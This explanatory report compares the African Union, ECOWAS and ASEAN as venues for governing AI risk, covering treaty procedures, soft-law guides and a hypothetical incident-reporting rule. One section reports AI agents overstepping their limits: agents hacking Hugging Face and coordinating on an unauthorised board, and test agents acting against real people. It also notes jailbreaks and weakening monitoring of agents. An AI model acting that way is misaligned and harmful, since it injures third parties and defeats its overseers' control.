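# Regional organisations as venues for governing AI and long-term technology risk: the African Union, ECOWAS and ASEAN

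## Regional organisations and the technology risks they are asked to govern

A regional organisation is a body that states in one part of the world set up by treaty, with its own summit, ministerial meetings and secretariat (its permanent staff). The African Union (AU), the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are three examples. Governments founded them to end colonial rule, trade more freely and keep the peace between neighbours, long before artificial intelligence (AI) became a diplomatic issue. Since 2024 the AU has adopted a continental AI strategy, and ASEAN has issued a guide on AI governance and agreed to establish a safety network. Whether such organisations can help with the gravest and slowest-moving dangers of AI depends on how they work and what those dangers are.

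### Members, purposes and machinery

The AU's 55 member states cover the whole continent. Its predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), was founded in May 1963, when the heads of 32 independent states signed its charter in Addis Ababa. By the African Union's own account, the OAU worked mainly to rid Africa of colonialism and apartheid and to defend its members' sovereignty. By 1999 African leaders wanted to shift the focus to growth and economic integration, and they launched the AU in Durban in July 2002. The AU's present aims include promoting research, particularly in science and technology, and defending common African positions in international negotiations.

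The AU can adopt a policy for the continent without some of its member governments taking part. It suspended Mali in June 2021 after a military takeover, and Mali has been absent from its meetings since. The suspension still stood when the head of the AU's secretariat visited in July 2026, according to *Mahmoud Ali Youssouf en mission à Bamako pour relancer le dialogue* (2026), from the Malian news site aBamako. In October, Sudan was asking the AU to restore its full membership, according to allAfrica's *Foreign Minister* (2026).

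ECOWAS is smaller, and its purpose is more plainly economic. West African states signed its founding treaty in Lagos in May 1975. The *Economic Community of West African States Revised Treaty* (1993) sets the goal of an economic union through free trade, free movement of people, a common external tariff and a shared currency. In the preamble, member states accept that integration "may demand the partial and gradual pooling of national sovereignties". The AU counts ECOWAS among the eight regional economic communities that serve as its building blocks.

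Twelve states belong to ECOWAS today: Benin, Cape Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Nigeria, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Togo. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military governments, left on 29 January 2025, the date given on Awajis' reference page *ECOWAS Member States*. ECOWAS's own *Member States* page still gives fifteen countries in its text, although its footer gives twelve.

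Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok in August 1967 with a declaration that linked economic and social progress to regional peace and stability. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam joined later, and Timor-Leste became the eleventh member in October 2025. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026) describes the new emblem that leaders unveiled in Manila a year later to mark Timor-Leste's entry.

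The names of the working parts differ, but the layers are much the same.

| | African Union | ECOWAS | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1963 (as the Organisation of African Unity); relaunched 2002 | 1975; treaty revised 1993 | 1967 |
| Members, December 2026 | 55 | 12 | 11 |
| Summit | Assembly, at least once a year | Authority, at least once a year | ASEAN Summit, usually twice a year |
| Ministers | Executive Council; specialised committees | Council of Ministers | Foreign, economic and sectoral ministers |
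| Secretariat | AU Commission, Addis Ababa | ECOWAS Commission, Abuja | ASEAN Secretariat, Jakarta |

A summit brings together presidents and prime ministers. The African Union's summit is the Assembly, which under the Constitutive Act, the AU's founding treaty, sets common policy, adopts the budget, checks whether members comply and appoints the head of the Commission. Ministers meet more often and do the preparatory work. In the AU they coordinate policy in listed fields, including science and technology, and may hand detailed work to committees of ministers or senior officials. The secretariat drafts papers and budgets, convenes the meetings and carries out the decisions of leaders and ministers. How far these decisions bind member states varies considerably between the three organisations.

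The ECOWAS treaty requires one ministerial session immediately before the summit, and in July 2026 ministers met in Freetown in the days before their leaders arrived. On 19 July, President Bassirou Diomaye Faye of Senegal took over the chair of the summit, and General Birame Diop received the presidency of the Commission, effective from September (ECOWAS, 2026). ASEAN's digital trade agreement followed a similar order in November. Ministers signed it on a Saturday, and the Philippine president passed it to the Secretary-General at the opening of the summit the next day.

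Leaders thus have a few days a year to discuss everything the region faces. The agenda for the three-day programme in Manila included energy security, food security and economic cooperation. A danger that may not appear for ten years gets onto the agenda only if a minister or secretariat official puts it there.

### What counts as a long-term technology risk

Long-term technology risk is the risk of large-scale harm from a technology, where the harm may be rare or take years to appear. Governments therefore find it easy to put off dealing with it. Even if the harm is years away, prevention may need to start now, because laws, laboratories and trained staff also take years to build. The risks discussed here come mostly from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

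**Misuse** occurs when a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or getting help with making a biological weapon. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) summarises a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models. According to the summary, AISI had tested more than 30 models and found rapid gains in both offensive and defensive cyber tasks, and knowledge well beyond that of PhD-level experts in parts of chemistry and biology. Every model it tested was vulnerable to jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards. Models have improved in the year since. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to turn knowledge into a weapon. But a single major attack could do serious harm,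 and governments can go years without one and wrongly conclude that the danger is small.

**Loss of human control** is a different kind of failure because nobody intends the harm. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, does something its operators did not want and could not stop in time. This happened in 2026, at least on a modest scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined an incident in which agents run by OpenAI, the American developer, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Roughly 700 of them took part, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026),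 although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and together they pursued goals that none could have reached alone.

The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in which agents in one of the institute's cyber tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. Both cases arose during evaluations, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. But they show that specialists failed to contain agents they knew were capable of attacks.

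Operators mostly guard against this by monitoring. Typically, one AI system reviews the actions another takes and the reasoning it writes out while planning, and blocks harmful steps before they take effect. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Two months earlier, the Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk.

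None of this happened in Africa or Southeast Asia, but a bank in Lagos or a port in Manila that installs an AI agent takes on any weaknesses in monitoring that come with it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists critical infrastructure and financial services among the settings where agents may work, and notes that the potential harm grows with an agent's access.

**Slow dependence on foreign systems** can build up through ordinary purchases, without any attack or malfunction. A government buys a cloud service, then an AI model that runs on it, then builds its tax office or schools around the model. Each purchase may be sensible, but after a decade switching costs so much that the supplier's prices, technical standards and home government's policies shape what the country can do. The legal scholar Anu Bradford has described a digital world with American, Chinese and European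 centres of power. Drawing on that account, *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) identifies procurement, technical standards, commercial dependence and switching costs as the channels through which one country's rules take effect in another. Such accounts present Africa mainly as a buyer of American platforms and Chinese equipment and a receiver of European rules, a picture Spiniello finds incomplete but not baseless. Dependence is the least dramatic of these dangers, and its start is the hardest to date.

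### Arguments for a regional venue

Supporters of regional governance make four arguments. Settling them requires evidence, and each implies something that one can look for in the organisations' record.

Pooling expertise is the first argument for regional governance because testing frontier models takes specialists whom few governments employ. AISI has done this work since 2023, and repairing its own security after the August incident occupied several of its teams, with help from Britain's national cybersecurity agency. Guinea-Bissau or Laos is unlikely to build such an institute. Twelve or 55 states might support one between them, or at least a small team able to read the British findings and explain what they mean for local banks and ministries. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, a mapping of the continent's rules by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni published in November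 2026, describes uneven national progress and calls for stronger institutions and regional coordination. The argument holds only if a region has experts to pool and someone pays them. Evidence of that would be named people in post who have produced assessments that governments used.

Officials most readily argue for regional governance on the grounds that harm crosses borders. In *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn (2026) told a conference in Shanghai that the benefits and risks of AI "know no borders" and that no country, large or small, could address the technology alone. The premise is sound, but a computer attack or a pathogen crosses the edge of a region as easily as the border of a state, so by itself it is an argument for the United Nations. A narrower argument for regional organisations is that neighbours share particular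 things. West African countries cooperate on electricity through the West African Power Pool, an ECOWAS agency, and their citizens move freely between member states. A failure in one country's grid or hospitals may reach the country next door well before it reaches anyone else, so those two governments have the most reason to plan together.

The claim about bargaining weight has historical support, at least in Africa. The AU credits its predecessor with giving members a way to speak together against apartheid and so helping to build an international consensus. Spiniello sees the AU's AI strategy as a possible instrument of the same sort, through which African states could agree on priorities before global negotiations reach their final stages. Market size may also give a bloc leverage. Spiniello notes that European law affects foreign companies because they want access to the European market.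 ASEAN's digital economy passed US$300 billion in sales in 2025, and Kao cites a projection of US$2 trillion by 2030. Yet market size gives leverage only to a group that can credibly threaten to restrict access. Kao's speech also presented a partnership with China as the way to keep AI governance from being shaped "only by the largest powers", but a bloc in such a partnership can end up adding to a large power's influence. Showing that a bloc has bargaining weight would require tracing a change in a treaty text or a company's conduct to a regional position.

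Finally, a regional organisation sits between small states and the UN. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, partly to widen a discussion in which, Spiniello observes, countries with less AI capacity have had little influence. A small delegation gets more time in a regional meeting of 11 or 12 states than in a UN meeting of nearly 200. Regional organisations can also follow up on UN meetings with their members. According to Kao, the Geneva meeting closed with the message that success would depend on what governments did before they met again the following year, and a regional secretariat is well placed to ask its members what they have done.

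### Arguments against

The most obvious objection is duplication. Ghana has its own government and belongs to ECOWAS, the AU and the UN. If each level writes an AI strategy and convenes an expert group, the same few Ghanaian officials may spend their time travelling between meetings. The AU's founding treaty addresses such overlap by making it an objective of the Union to coordinate and harmonise the policies of the regional economic communities. ECOWAS's treaty states that ECOWAS should ultimately be the only economic community in its region. Defenders can reply that some repetition is harmless, or even useful, if one body negotiates abroad while another helps ministries at home. But the bodies would have to actually divide the work this way, and a treaty clause does not ensure that they do.

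Weak powers are a more serious problem. The AU's Constitutive Act lists non-interference in members' internal affairs among its principles, and most of what regional bodies have produced on AI so far is soft law, meaning guides, strategies and declarations that states endorse but have no legal duty to follow. Members can also leave, as three did from ECOWAS. Leaders are aware of these limits. At the July 2026 summit, ECOWAS reported, the outgoing chair, President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone, called for strategic foresight and told colleagues that the organisation's next fifty years would be defined by results, not by the declarations they adopted. A secretariat can still influence its members without compelling them, by warning them early or writing a procurement clause that ministries copy. Weak powers matter most where prevention requires a government or company to give up something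 it wants.

The objection specific to AI is that no member of the three organisations is home to a frontier developer. The companies that build the most capable models are chiefly American and Chinese, and they make the decisions that matter most for loss of control, such as how to train a model and when to release it. Even Britain relies on developers' cooperation, as AISI says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for them. METR's investigators learned what OpenAI's agents had done by spending six days on the company's premises. The AU or ASEAN would have to obtain similar access from further away and with less to offer in return.

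A regional body's influence depends on the risk. It has little over the training of a model in California, and somewhat more over whether its members' power companies let an agent built on that model control the grid. Its members have the most say over how dependent they become on AI suppliers, because they sign the contracts.

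## How regional AI rules are made and when they bind member states

Suppose a region's governments want to know when AI systems fail badly. They propose that any company or public body running an AI system must tell a national authority within 72 hours if the system kills someone, cuts off an essential service or acts outside its operators' control. The authority would then send a summary to a regional office, which would warn the other members. If an AI agent froze payments at a bank in Lagos, regulators in Accra would hear within days and could check whether Ghanaian banks ran the same product.

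The hypothetical rule is modest, since it bans nothing and does not require any developer to change a model. It still needs both regional and national law, because regional texts mostly bind governments, and a bank usually has a duty to report only once its own country has written that duty into law. Governments can therefore block the rule by declining to accept it, or by accepting it and then passing no national law.

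### The African Union: adoption first, ratification much later

AU Commission staff would prepare a draft and take it to the AU's specialised technical committees, which are made up of ministers or senior officials. The committee for communications and digital technology would debate the substance, such as whether a 72-hour deadline is realistic for a country with a very small cybersecurity team. The committee for justice and legal affairs would review the wording. The draft would then go to the Executive Council, usually made up of foreign ministers, and on to the Assembly.

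Under the AU's founding treaty, the Council and the Assembly decide by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority, which today means 37 of the 55 members, so no single government has a veto. But leaders prefer consensus, so a determined minority can often get a clause softened long before any vote.

When the African Union's Assembly adopts a treaty, it only opens the text for states to accept. A state takes on the treaty's duties by ratifying it, or formally agreeing to be bound, so a government that argued against the treaty can decline to ratify. The Assembly's rules of procedure also provide for regulations and directives that bind members without ratification, but the Assembly has seldom used them. It chose a treaty for the closest precedent to an AI incident rule, the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, commonly called the Malabo Convention.

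The Malabo Convention criminalises various cyber activities, requires states to set up data protection authorities and promotes information sharing between countries, according to Digital Watch's *African Union adopts Malabo Convention*. A duty to report AI incidents would fit easily with those provisions.

Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024), a presentation on cyber diplomacy, traces the convention's adoption from a 2009 declaration, which the AU summit endorsed the following year. A first draft appeared in 2011, and the communications committee endorsed it in 2012. Consultations ran into 2013, when opponents started an online petition against the convention. The justice committee validated the text in 2014, and the Assembly adopted it that June.

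Five years from declaration to adoption is unremarkable for a treaty among more than fifty states. The next stage took almost nine. Article 36 of the convention sets a threshold of 15 ratifications, as OneTrust DataGuidance's *Africa* explains. Mauritania deposited the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023), and the convention entered into force 30 days later, on 8 June. (Diplo's timeline gives 2024, which does not fit the deposit date.)

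Fifteen states are little more than a quarter of the AU's membership, and the number has grown slowly since. Youth Democracy Cohort, which campaigns for ratification, counts 20 parties as of 2026. On that count, 35 members are still not bound by the convention, which the Assembly adopted twelve years ago.

States stall at different stages of the process. The African Union's (2024) status list of 8 July 2024 shows that Algeria and Botswana had not signed, and that Benin and Chad had signed in 2015 but not ratified. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 but did not deposit the document with the AU until February 2022, so its ratification did not count towards the threshold for those fifteen months. Speaking in Banjul in October 2025, Janet Ramatoulie Sallah-Njie, vice-chair of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, urged governments to ratify. The Gambia was among those that had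 not, as allAfrica's *Gambia* reported.

The ratification procedure alone does not explain Malabo's delay. The agreement that created the African Continental Free Trade Area needed 22 ratifications, seven more than Malabo, and reached that number about thirteen months after leaders signed it in March 2018. Leaders had made free trade a flagship project and expected to gain from it, whereas Malabo mostly required them to staff new offices and pass new laws. An AI incident treaty would be more like Malabo. If the Commission produced a first draft in 2027, the treaty would enter into force in 2039 at Malabo's pace. It could do so in 2031 at the pace of the free trade agreement, which took four years from the launch of negotiations.

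Little would happen to a state that ratified the Malabo Convention and did nothing. The convention provides for monitoring and progress reports, and for negotiation or mediation of disputes between parties. No AU body can fine a government for failing to set up a data protection authority. The AU's founding treaty lets the Assembly impose political and economic sanctions on members that ignore its decisions, but leaders have used sanctions mainly for coups and unpaid contributions.

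### ECOWAS: binding law without ratification

ECOWAS used to make its rules through protocols, many of which waited years for ratification. Its members changed the system in 2006, and the heads of state can now adopt supplementary acts, which bind every member without ratification. The Council of Ministers can adopt regulations, which apply directly inside each country, and directives, which set a goal and let each government choose how to meet it.

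The incident rule would start in the ECOWAS Commission's department for infrastructure, energy and digitalisation in Abuja. National experts and the ministers for digital affairs would review it before the Council of Ministers considered it and sent it to the summit. The treaty provides for decisions by unanimity, consensus or a two-thirds majority, depending on the subject. Since leaders usually seek consensus, a reluctant president could delay the rule at the summit. Once the summit had adopted it, the rule would not need separate approval from that president's parliament.

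ECOWAS used this power for data protection in 2010, four years before the AU adopted the Malabo Convention. Its Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection requires each member to pass a data protection law and set up an authority to apply it. The Act covers The Gambia, so since 2010 the country has had obligations to other ECOWAS members that include much of what the African Commission was still urging it to accept in 2025.

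Member states have been slow to comply. Nigeria, which has more than half of the region's people, passed a general data protection statute only in 2023. ECOWAS's *Strengthening Regional Data Ecosystems* (2025), a presentation to a workshop in Banjul, still lists "encourage establishment of National Data protection Authorities" among future tasks, fifteen years after the act made them compulsory. A supplementary act removes the wait for ratification, but each government still has to draft a bill, find a budget and hire staff. An AI incident office would need the same, plus staff who can tell a software fault from an agent that has exceeded its instructions.

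ECOWAS also has a court for disputes of this kind, which the AU lacks. A member state or the head of the Commission can bring a case to the Community Court of Justice in Abuja against another member that fails to meet its obligations under Community law. If Togo never set up a required incident office, for example, Ghana could in principle sue. Governments rarely want to sue a neighbour for failing to write a regulation, and individuals complaining of human rights violations have brought most of the Court's cases.

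The ECOWAS Court of Justice has shown that it will rule on technology. In 2020 it found that Togo had violated freedom of expression by shutting down the internet during protests in 2017, and in 2022 it held that Nigeria's suspension of Twitter was unlawful. A person harmed by an AI system could try the same route by arguing that the system's failure breached a right such as privacy. But such a suit would come after the harm and would not warn regulators in neighbouring countries. The Court also depends on national authorities to carry out its judgments, and governments have left many of them unenforced. The treaty allows the heads of state to suspend loans or voting rights when a member defaults on its obligations, so the final decision rests with the defaulting government's peers.

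A state can also avoid regional rules by leaving the organisation that made them. Burkina Faso, one of the three states that left ECOWAS, had neither signed nor ratified the African Union's Malabo Convention by July 2024. Unless it has joined the convention since, it may now have no regional data protection duty.

ECOWAS does not appear to have adopted any binding AI instrument, although its powers might make it seem the most likely of the three organisations to have done so. In the February 2025 presentation, AI is a subject of a planned regional guide, along with the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet). The guide would address "training needs, infrastructure requirements, connectivity, and software". These are the concerns of governments that want more AI in their public services and have little AI to restrict.

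The department's legislative queue is probably another reason. The same presentation lists revisions of the 2010 data protection act and the 2011 directive on cybercrime, as well as a new act on open data. Revised rules on electronic transactions and a further act on digital identity were to follow. All of these serve the ECOWAS 2024–2029 digital strategy, which aims to create a single digital market, and an AI safety law would compete for the same drafters. ECOWAS also tends to harmonise rules that some of its members already have, and few of them have national AI laws.

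Officials who wanted an incident rule could add a clause to the data protection act or the cybercrime directive, both already under revision, which would be much quicker than starting a new act. Neither text fits perfectly. The data protection act concerns personal data, and an AI agent that trips a power grid may expose none. When an agent goes beyond its instructions, there may be no offender, so the cybercrime directive, which concerns offences, may not apply. But a clause that covered half of all serious incidents would still be useful to the regional office.

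### ASEAN: consensus and a digital treaty

ASEAN has no equivalent of a supplementary act. Under the ASEAN Charter, in force since December 2008, members decide by consultation and consensus and commit to non-interference in one another's internal affairs. Any of the eleven governments could block the incident rule at any level where officials discussed it. If consensus failed, the question would go to the summit under the Charter, where leaders could use another way of deciding only if they first agreed on it.

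Non-interference would also shape what a treaty requires, because a government may regard a failure in its own power grid as an internal matter and a duty to notify its neighbours as an intrusion. A treaty can also enter into force without the country that matters most. ASEAN's 2002 agreement on smoke haze did so without Indonesia, which took twelve years to ratify it.

Supporters of the incident rule could take it to ASEAN's digital ministers, whose work has produced voluntary guides on AI. If they wanted legal force, they would do better with the economic ministers, who negotiate treaties. The latest of these is the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), a digital trade agreement which they signed in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, Straits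 Times).

Economic ministers launched the talks on 3 September 2023, according to ASEAN, and gave the work to a committee of officials on electronic commerce and the digital economy. By October 2025 the negotiators had settled much of the text, but hard questions about data remained. On 7 May 2026 ministers meeting in Cebu told senior economic officials to resolve everything still open, and the officials finished between 27 and 29 May, according to the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026). The need for consensus had kept parts of the agreement open for more than two and a half years, and the ministers' instruction helped to close them within about three weeks.

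The agreement covers AI, though apparently only lightly. ASEAN's *Framework for Negotiating DEFA* (2023), which set the terms of the talks, aimed to establish "mechanisms for regulatory cooperation" so that standards and regulations could keep up with technologies such as AI. In July 2026, Kao described the result as cooperation on emerging technologies that prepares for regulatory frameworks, which implies that the frameworks will come later. After the signing, *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026), published by the Philippine outlet VERA Files, listed the areas of cooperation, including AI as a technology to use for innovation. Neither that list nor the chair's statement mentions any duty to test AI systems, restrict them or report their failures.

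The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, written before the agreement was signed, says that members had largely finished the provisions on AI, cybersecurity and the movement of skilled workers by October 2025. According to the foundation, these subjects were less sensitive, so members could agree to "broad principles and co-operative measures". Provisions on cross-border data flows, personal data, digital identity and payments took longer because they touched existing national laws.

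The negotiators therefore probably agreed on AI early because the AI provisions required little of them. Wired-Gov noted in June 2026 that the text was not yet public, and the exact wording matters because "shall report" and "shall endeavour to cooperate" create very different duties. According to the available descriptions, DEFA binds its members to cooperate on AI, which a government could do by sending officials to meetings. An incident-reporting rule would be one of the difficult subjects because reports of serious failures would contain details of banks, hospitals and power stations. The foundation lists critical infrastructure among the kinds of sensitive data that some ASEAN governments insist on controlling.

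DEFA also covers the protection of source code, according to Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026). This might hinder incident investigations. In other trade agreements, such clauses stop governments from demanding a foreign company's code as a condition of selling its software, often with exceptions for regulators or critical infrastructure. The incident rule should be unaffected because it covers only reporting, but an investigator who wanted to examine the system afterwards would need to rely on whatever exceptions DEFA contains.

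Still, supporters of an incident-reporting rule could add it to DEFA. The foundation expects the agreement to develop through later protocols and implementing arrangements, and one of those could contain the reporting duty. Members could also use the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, under which countries that are ready go ahead and the others join later. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, told Cepeda that this flexibility lets ASEAN avoid moving at the pace of its slowest member. For example, Singapore and Malaysia could begin exchanging incident reports while Laos and Cambodia built the offices to receive them. However, the countries least able to detect a failing AI system would be the last to receive warnings, unless the first group agreed to share them more widely.

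DEFA is not yet binding. Singapore's trade ministry says that it will enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. Xinhua attributes a somewhat earlier date, "early 2027", to the ASEAN Secretariat. A Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld early in 2026 that the text would first go through domestic approval in ASEAN countries, and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. The timetable could slip, as it did for the e-commerce agreement that DEFA replaces, which ASEAN members finished signing in January 2019 and which took effect in December 2021.

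Timor-Leste will take longer still. As a new member, it has to accede separately to ASEAN's treaties, Gan (2026) told Singapore's parliament in *Written reply to PQ on Bilateral Economic Engagement Strategies*. Its representatives took part in the Manila signing, but its formal accession to DEFA depends on further procedures, according to Radar Digital.

If a member broke the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA), another government could in principle use ASEAN's procedure for economic disputes. Members have hardly ever used that procedure, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada expects DEFA to depend more on training, phased implementation and coordination between regulators. ASEAN has no court where a company or citizen could bring a case.

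### What the European Union can do differently

The European Union (EU) already has a version of the imaginary rule. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the elected European Parliament and the member governments then adopted it. The governments voted by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the population, so one reluctant government could not block the law. Because the act is a regulation, it binds companies directly, without ratification by 27 national parliaments, and the Commission can fine developers that break it. ECOWAS regulations also apply directly, so on paper West Africa has the same legal tool. But ECOWAS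 lacks a regulator with staff and powers like the Commission's, and it lacks the leverage of the EU's much richer market of about 450 million people.

### Is soft law faster?

Officials who prefer guides and strategies argue that AI changes too quickly for treaties. A guide needs no ratification, and ministers can revise it at their next meeting. The dates on which regional instruments were adopted and took effect mostly support this argument.

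| Instrument | Form | Work began | Adopted or signed | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malabo Convention | Treaty | 2011 (first draft) | June 2014 | In force June 2023 for states that ratified |
| DEFA | Treaty | September 2023 | November 2026 | Entry into force due in 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Directly binding regulation | April 2021 | 2024 | In force August 2024; duties phased in |
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | Voluntary guide | February 2023 | 2024 | Expanded in 2025 to cover generative AI |

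ASEAN adopted its AI guide, expanded it and approved a roadmap for responsible AI while its economic officials were negotiating DEFA. Similarly, the African Union had a continental AI strategy ten years after adopting the Malabo Convention, when most of its members had not yet ratified it.

The case for easier revision is at least as strong. ASEAN needed about a year to extend its guide to generative AI, which produces text and images. ECOWAS began revising its data protection act in 2024, fourteen years after adopting it. For the Malabo Convention, Diplo's timeline notes the arrival of "revisionists" in 2023, the year the treaty took effect. Diallo argues in *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* that the convention needs continual updating. Governments drafted it before today's AI systems existed, and any amendment would need support from states that took years to accept the original.

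Soft law has less of an advantage in speed than this comparison suggests. Most of the Malabo Convention's delay came from ratification, which ECOWAS no longer needs for a supplementary act. The EU's AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law, about as long as ASEAN took to negotiate and sign DEFA, and it imposes enforceable duties on AI companies. Soft law is not always carried out quickly after it is adopted, either. ASEAN leaders declared in October 2025 that they would establish an AI safety network, and nine months later Kao was still promising that it would be formally established by the end of 2026.

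Speed also matters less for some rules than for others. A voluntary guide can work well when the reader wants the advice, for example when a ministry buying its first AI system wants to know what to ask the supplier. But voluntary incident reports would come mainly from those with the least to hide, because the organisation with the information usually has a reason to keep it quiet. A bank whose AI agent has lost customers' money may fear a run on its deposits, and a government may not want its neighbours to know that its grid is fragile.

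Drafters can get some of the advantages of both binding rules and easily updated ones by splitting a rule in two. A short binding text would contain the duty to report serious incidents and name who receives the reports. The parts that date quickly, such as the definition of a serious incident and the list of systems covered, would go into an annex that ministers could change without new ratification. ECOWAS could do this now with a supplementary act, and ASEAN could do it with a protocol to its Digital Economy Framework Agreement once that is in force. In the AU, either at least some members would first have to ratify another treaty, or the Assembly would have to use the binding regulations that its own rules already allow.

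## What the regional AI frameworks say about risk and how far states follow them

The AU's and ASEAN's main AI texts are soft law, so their value depends on how much guidance they give on serious risks and whether national officials use them when writing strategies and laws. ECOWAS has been consulting on a common approach.

### The African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The AU's work on an AI strategy began in 2019, when communications ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh asked member states to set up a working group. Ministers approved an outline in November 2023, the Commission held online consultations the following April, and the Executive Council adopted the full text in Accra in July 2024. Adoption took nearly five years, about as long as it did for the Malabo Convention, but the strategy, unlike the convention, does not need to be ratified.

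The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas and fifteen action areas, which fit together roughly as follows.

| Focus area | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Harnessing the benefits of AI | Public services; priority sectors such as farming, health and education; private companies; start-ups |
| Building capabilities | Data and computing; information integrity and media literacy; skills; research |
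| Addressing risks | Governance and regulation; ethical principles; technical standards for safety and security |
| Stimulating investment | Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | Coordination within Africa; a role in global AI governance; partnerships with other regions |

Three of the framework's fifteen action areas deal mainly with risk. The framework is written for governments that want more AI, and it cites an estimate that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion to the African economy. It also describes at length what holds the continent back: patchy internet use, little local data, few powerful computers and a shortage of specialists.

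The AU's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members were to write governance rules and national strategies, raise money, and train staff in the Commission, the regional economic communities and national governments. The AU also planned to create an advisory board and designate centres of excellence by the end of 2026. The main projects are to begin in the second phase, which starts in 2028 after a review in 2027.

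The first phase ends in December 2026, and outsiders will struggle to judge whether it succeeded. The strategy sets no target for how many governments should have a national strategy by then, and few of its commitments can be counted. Two exceptions are an annual conference on AI safety and security and two financing forums before 2030.

The AU intended to track progress with an African AI readiness index and an online dashboard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI policies, and its entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), updated in May, still describes the index as planned. The entry mainly summarises the strategy, so it is weak evidence of what the AU has built since. The strategy set no deadline for the index, so the AU could reach the 2027 review without its main tool for measuring progress.

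The African Union gives national governments the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, which means turning the regional text into national policy. Its strategy includes some quite specific suggestions, such as a public register of the AI systems in use in a country, listing the groups each system may affect, any incidents it has caused and how to complain. A government that kept such a register would have part of what it needs for the 72-hour incident rule imagined earlier. It would still have to require companies to report incidents, and the strategy suggests no deadline for reporting or penalty for failing to report.

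### ASEAN's guide, its expansion and its roadmap

ASEAN has three main texts on AI. Digital ministers endorsed the first, the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, in Singapore on 2 February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. The council, which represents American companies in the region, called the guide's "light-touch" approach pragmatic and contrasted it with the EU's AI Act.

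ASEAN (2024) wrote the guide mainly for companies that build or use "traditional AI", meaning systems that classify data or make predictions and recommendations. The guide is voluntary and does not override national law. Its seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

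The guide is most practical on how closely people should supervise a system. A company first assesses the risk, for which an annex provides a template, and then chooses one of three arrangements: a person makes each final decision, a person watches and can step in, or the system runs without a person involved. A bank might let software sort customer emails unsupervised, for example, but have an employee approve every refusal of a mortgage. This is sensible advice for a system that makes one decision at a time, but it helps less with an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps in an afternoon, because the supervisor may be unable to follow them.

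In January 2025 digital ministers approved two more texts, as Kao (2025), in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, recounted. One was the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which covers generative AI. ASEAN (2025) lists six present risks in it:

- mistakes, and users treating the system as if it were human
- false answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
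- infringement of intellectual property
- leaks of private or confidential information
- bias carried over from training data

The recommendations in the expanded guide fall under nine headings, including incident reporting, outside testing, security, and research on safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Each heading lists "areas for ASEAN to explore". The guide addresses these to regional policymakers and leaves out recommendations for national governments.

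The second text, the ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap (ASEAN, 2025), is meant to turn principles into steps for 2025 to 2030. It divides the work between regional and national projects. Digital ministers, their senior officials and a working group on AI governance are responsible for the regional projects, while national tasks depend on how ready each country is.

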